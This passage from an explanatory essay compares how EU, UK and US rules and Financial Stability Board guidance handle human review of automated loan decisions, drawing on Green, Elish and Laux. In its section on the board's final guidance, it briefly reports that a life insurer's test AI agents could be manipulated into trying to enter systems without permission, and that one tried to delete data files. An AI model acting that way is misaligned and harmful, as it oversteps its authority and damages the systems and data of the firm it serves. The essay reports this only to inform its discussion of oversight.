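The act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". When judging whether involvement was meaningful, a company has to consider how far it reached the decision through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can issue regulations on what does and does not count as meaningful. A reviewer's involvement would probably not count if they confirmed a score without looking at anything else, because the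 decision would then rest almost entirely on profiling.

Such a right can create a lot of work. Suppose the lender's software refuses 2,000 applicants a day and 5% of them, or 100 people, ask for a person to reconsider. If reviewers spend six minutes on each request, they need ten hours a day. If they call each customer and spend half an hour, as the Zhejiang loan officers did, they need 50 of the team's 60 hours, which leaves time to examine only 100 of the 600 routed cases. A lender that promises human review on request has to hire more reviewers, or the requests will take time away from the routed cases.

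The FCA relies mainly on general rules that make firms and their managers responsible for results. Under the Senior Managers Regime, named executives answer for particular parts of a business. The Consumer Duty requires firms to work towards good outcomes for retail customers. The Mills Review, a 2026 report for the FCA on AI in retail finance, left both regimes unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. The law firm expected the FCA to clarify how both regimes apply to autonomous AI.

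The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from the regulator's supervision of firms and from programmes in which firms test AI. Examples are easier to apply than a general duty, but firms may copy them without checking whether they suit their own products.

### American applicants get reasons

Federal law in the United States gives a refused applicant a right to an explanation, but no general right to have a person reconsider the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them.

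Under the regulation that implements the act, a lender must disclose its real reasons for refusing an applicant, even if the applicant won't see how they relate to repaying a loan. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. This duty is the same whether the software is a short list of rules or a neural network, so a lender that can't tell why its model refused someone can't comply.

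The official commentary on the regulation also covers lenders that combine software with human judgment. The reasons a lender gives for a refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the application failed the software's scoring, the lender must cite factors the software scored. If it passed scoring and an underwriter then refused it, the lender must cite factors the underwriter considered. Lenders therefore need to record the stage at which each application failed.

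A specific reason, such as "insufficient income," might help the couple with the severance pay. They would know which fact the software had missed and could call the lender or apply elsewhere, but nobody at the lender would have to listen. The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives applicants somewhat more power when the mistake is in a credit file. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report has to name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can get a free copy and dispute errors, and the agency has to investigate. This helps people who would otherwise never learn of an error in their file, but it doesn't help when the data is right and the model draws the wrong conclusion from it.

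American bank supervisors have long treated human judgment as part of *model risk management*, which means controlling the harm that a wrong or misused model can do. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge". They meant critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. They wrote that effective challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence".

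Those three conditions closely resemble the European ones, but the American challenger needs the power to change the model, whereas the European reviewer needs the power to change one applicant's result. Effective challenge might have caught the rule that a man with no current income is always a bad risk, but it would not have got him a loan that week.

The Federal Reserve and other agencies issued another document in 2026, which the Financial Stability Board cites in the part of its June draft on testing AI.

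### The Financial Stability Board's draft and final guidance

The Financial Stability Board published a draft of 12 sound practices on 10 June 2026. Under the tenth, financial institutions should have "appropriate and effective human oversight", matched to the risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use of AI.

Several suggestions under that heading go beyond putting a person in the process. Firms should reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions, track when they override the software, and use the patterns to improve both the software and the review. They should also check whether reviewers are good at reviewing. For AI agents, the draft treats it as a warning sign if people always approve what the agent proposes, or if they override it so often that the agent must be badly matched to its task.

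The draft suggests that a firm buying AI from a supplier find out how far the product allows meaningful oversight. A bank that doesn't check may discover after signing the contract that its reviewers can see a score but not the data behind it. The draft also says that machines may have to do much of the monitoring, but the firm and its staff remain accountable for what happens.

For AI agents, the June draft listed approval checkpoints for high-risk actions and for steps outside an agent's original task. It also suggested that firms with a growing number of agents adapt their personnel procedures and treat the agents as "synthetic employees".

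The final version appeared on 15 October. According to the Reuters report in The Express Tribune, the board strengthened the sections on agents after feedback on the draft and because more firms wanted to use agents. It called for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and for risk-based approval triggers. The draft already contained the basic idea, but setting triggers in advance gives a firm less room to decide case by case, perhaps under time pressure, that an approval isn't needed.

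The board also deleted the advice about synthetic employees and now warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. The deletion makes sense, because personnel controls depend on things that employees understand without being told. An employee told to clear a backlog of applications by Friday knows not to delete the files. The final report describes a life insurer whose test agents could be manipulated into trying to enter systems without permission, and one of them tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

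Some measures that resemble personnel management are still sensible. The June draft also suggested giving each agent its own identifier so that a firm can tell which one made a payment, and this requires no assumptions about how the agent thinks. It is riskier for a bank to give an agent more freedom after six good months, as it might a new employee, because the agent's next task may differ from its earlier ones in a way that a person could handle but the agent might not.

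DIGIT reports that the practices are voluntary and that firms can adapt them to their size and risks. The June draft also warned that following them doesn't release a firm from its obligations under national law. A small lender that uses AI only to sort its post can reasonably ignore most of them. The guidance could still influence supervisors, because the board coordinates the authorities that inspect banks. An inspector may ask a large bank why it has no approval triggers.

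### A right to be heard, or responsibility for the whole process

Regulators disagree about what human review is for. Data protection law in the EU and Britain treats it as a right that individual customers can claim. Some financial regulators doubt that people can check individual outputs as fast as modern systems produce them, as Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England argued about AI agents. These regulators prefer to rely on testing, limits and accountable managers.

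Accuracy is only one reason for an individual right to human review. Someone refused a home loan may reasonably want a person to listen and give an answer, even if the answer stays the same. Customers who appeal can also give reviewers information the software lacked, and the field studies found that people improved on software mainly when they had such information. A review after an appeal is therefore likely to be more productive than a second look at the same form.

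Appeals are a skewed sample of decisions, since customers rarely contest a loan they should not have received. A reviewer also cannot tell from a single file that the software wrongly refuses, say, 2% of applicants in one district and 1% in another. Finding that difference requires comparing thousands of decisions.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee software used by governments. It found evidence suggesting that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. It also found that the policies legitimise flawed software, because an agency can answer criticism of a bad algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and then has less reason to fix the algorithm or give it up.

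Green would shift the burden of proof to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that kind of decision and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. Banks don't answer to voters, so a bank's supervisor would have to review and approve its plan instead. The requirement to show that oversight works would suit lending well, because a bank can deliberately insert errors and measure how many its reviewers catch before it relies on them.

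In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, compares the person closest to an automated system, such as a reviewer, to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A person who serves as a *moral crumple zone* protects the system and its makers by taking the blame for events they had little control over. One of Elish's examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched off when the airspeed readings failed, and the crew suddenly had to fly an aircraft they had only been monitoring. The EDPS quotes Elish's view that people are bad at jumping into an emergency at the last minute.

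A 2018 accident in Arizona closely fits the argument. An Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was watching a show on a phone. According to the EDPS, investigators also faulted Uber because its system did too little to make sure the driver was paying attention. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

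A loan reviewer could end up in the same position. At 21.6 seconds a case, the illustrative lender's reviewers would sign off on 10,000 decisions a day, including nearly all of the 100 wrong ones. If a refusal led to a lawsuit, the file would show that a named employee had approved it.

Financial regulation already partly addresses Elish's concern. After the mistaken share sale in London, British regulators fined Citigroup for its weak controls, although a trader had dismissed the warnings. New York's regulator likewise penalised Coinbase rather than the contractors who had cleared its alerts badly. The Senior Managers Regime goes further by making a named executive answerable, who can change the software, the staffing and the deadlines. A bank can still discipline a reviewer for an error that the workload made likely.

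Green's critics can accept most of the evidence without accepting the conclusion. The EDPS agrees that organisations often use a human check as an excuse for deploying defective software, and says that oversight should complement good design rather than substitute for it. But it still considers oversight worthwhile if the organisation creates the right conditions. *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by the legal scholar Johann Laux, similarly accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes rules that allow for this, such as limited terms of office and collective decisions.

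The studies of lenders are also some evidence against the general claim that oversight fails. The Zhejiang officers raised profits slightly, and trade creditors with more discretion had fewer late payments. But these reviewers had private knowledge and real authority, so the results support Green's demand for evidence about each arrangement as much as they support oversight.

Audits and appeals cannot easily replace each other. An audit that cuts wrongful refusals from 1% to 0.5% does not help a customer in the remaining 0.5%, who needs a person with the power to reopen the file. An appeal helps that customer but leaves the faulty rule in place for the next one. Suppose the illustrative lender's software refuses every applicant living on severance pay, and they make up one in 4,000 applicants, or 50 people in a month of 20 working days. If one in five appeals and wins, ten get their loans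 and 40 do not. If the lender also notices what the ten appeals have in common and changes the rule, the next month's 50 applicants will not need to appeal.
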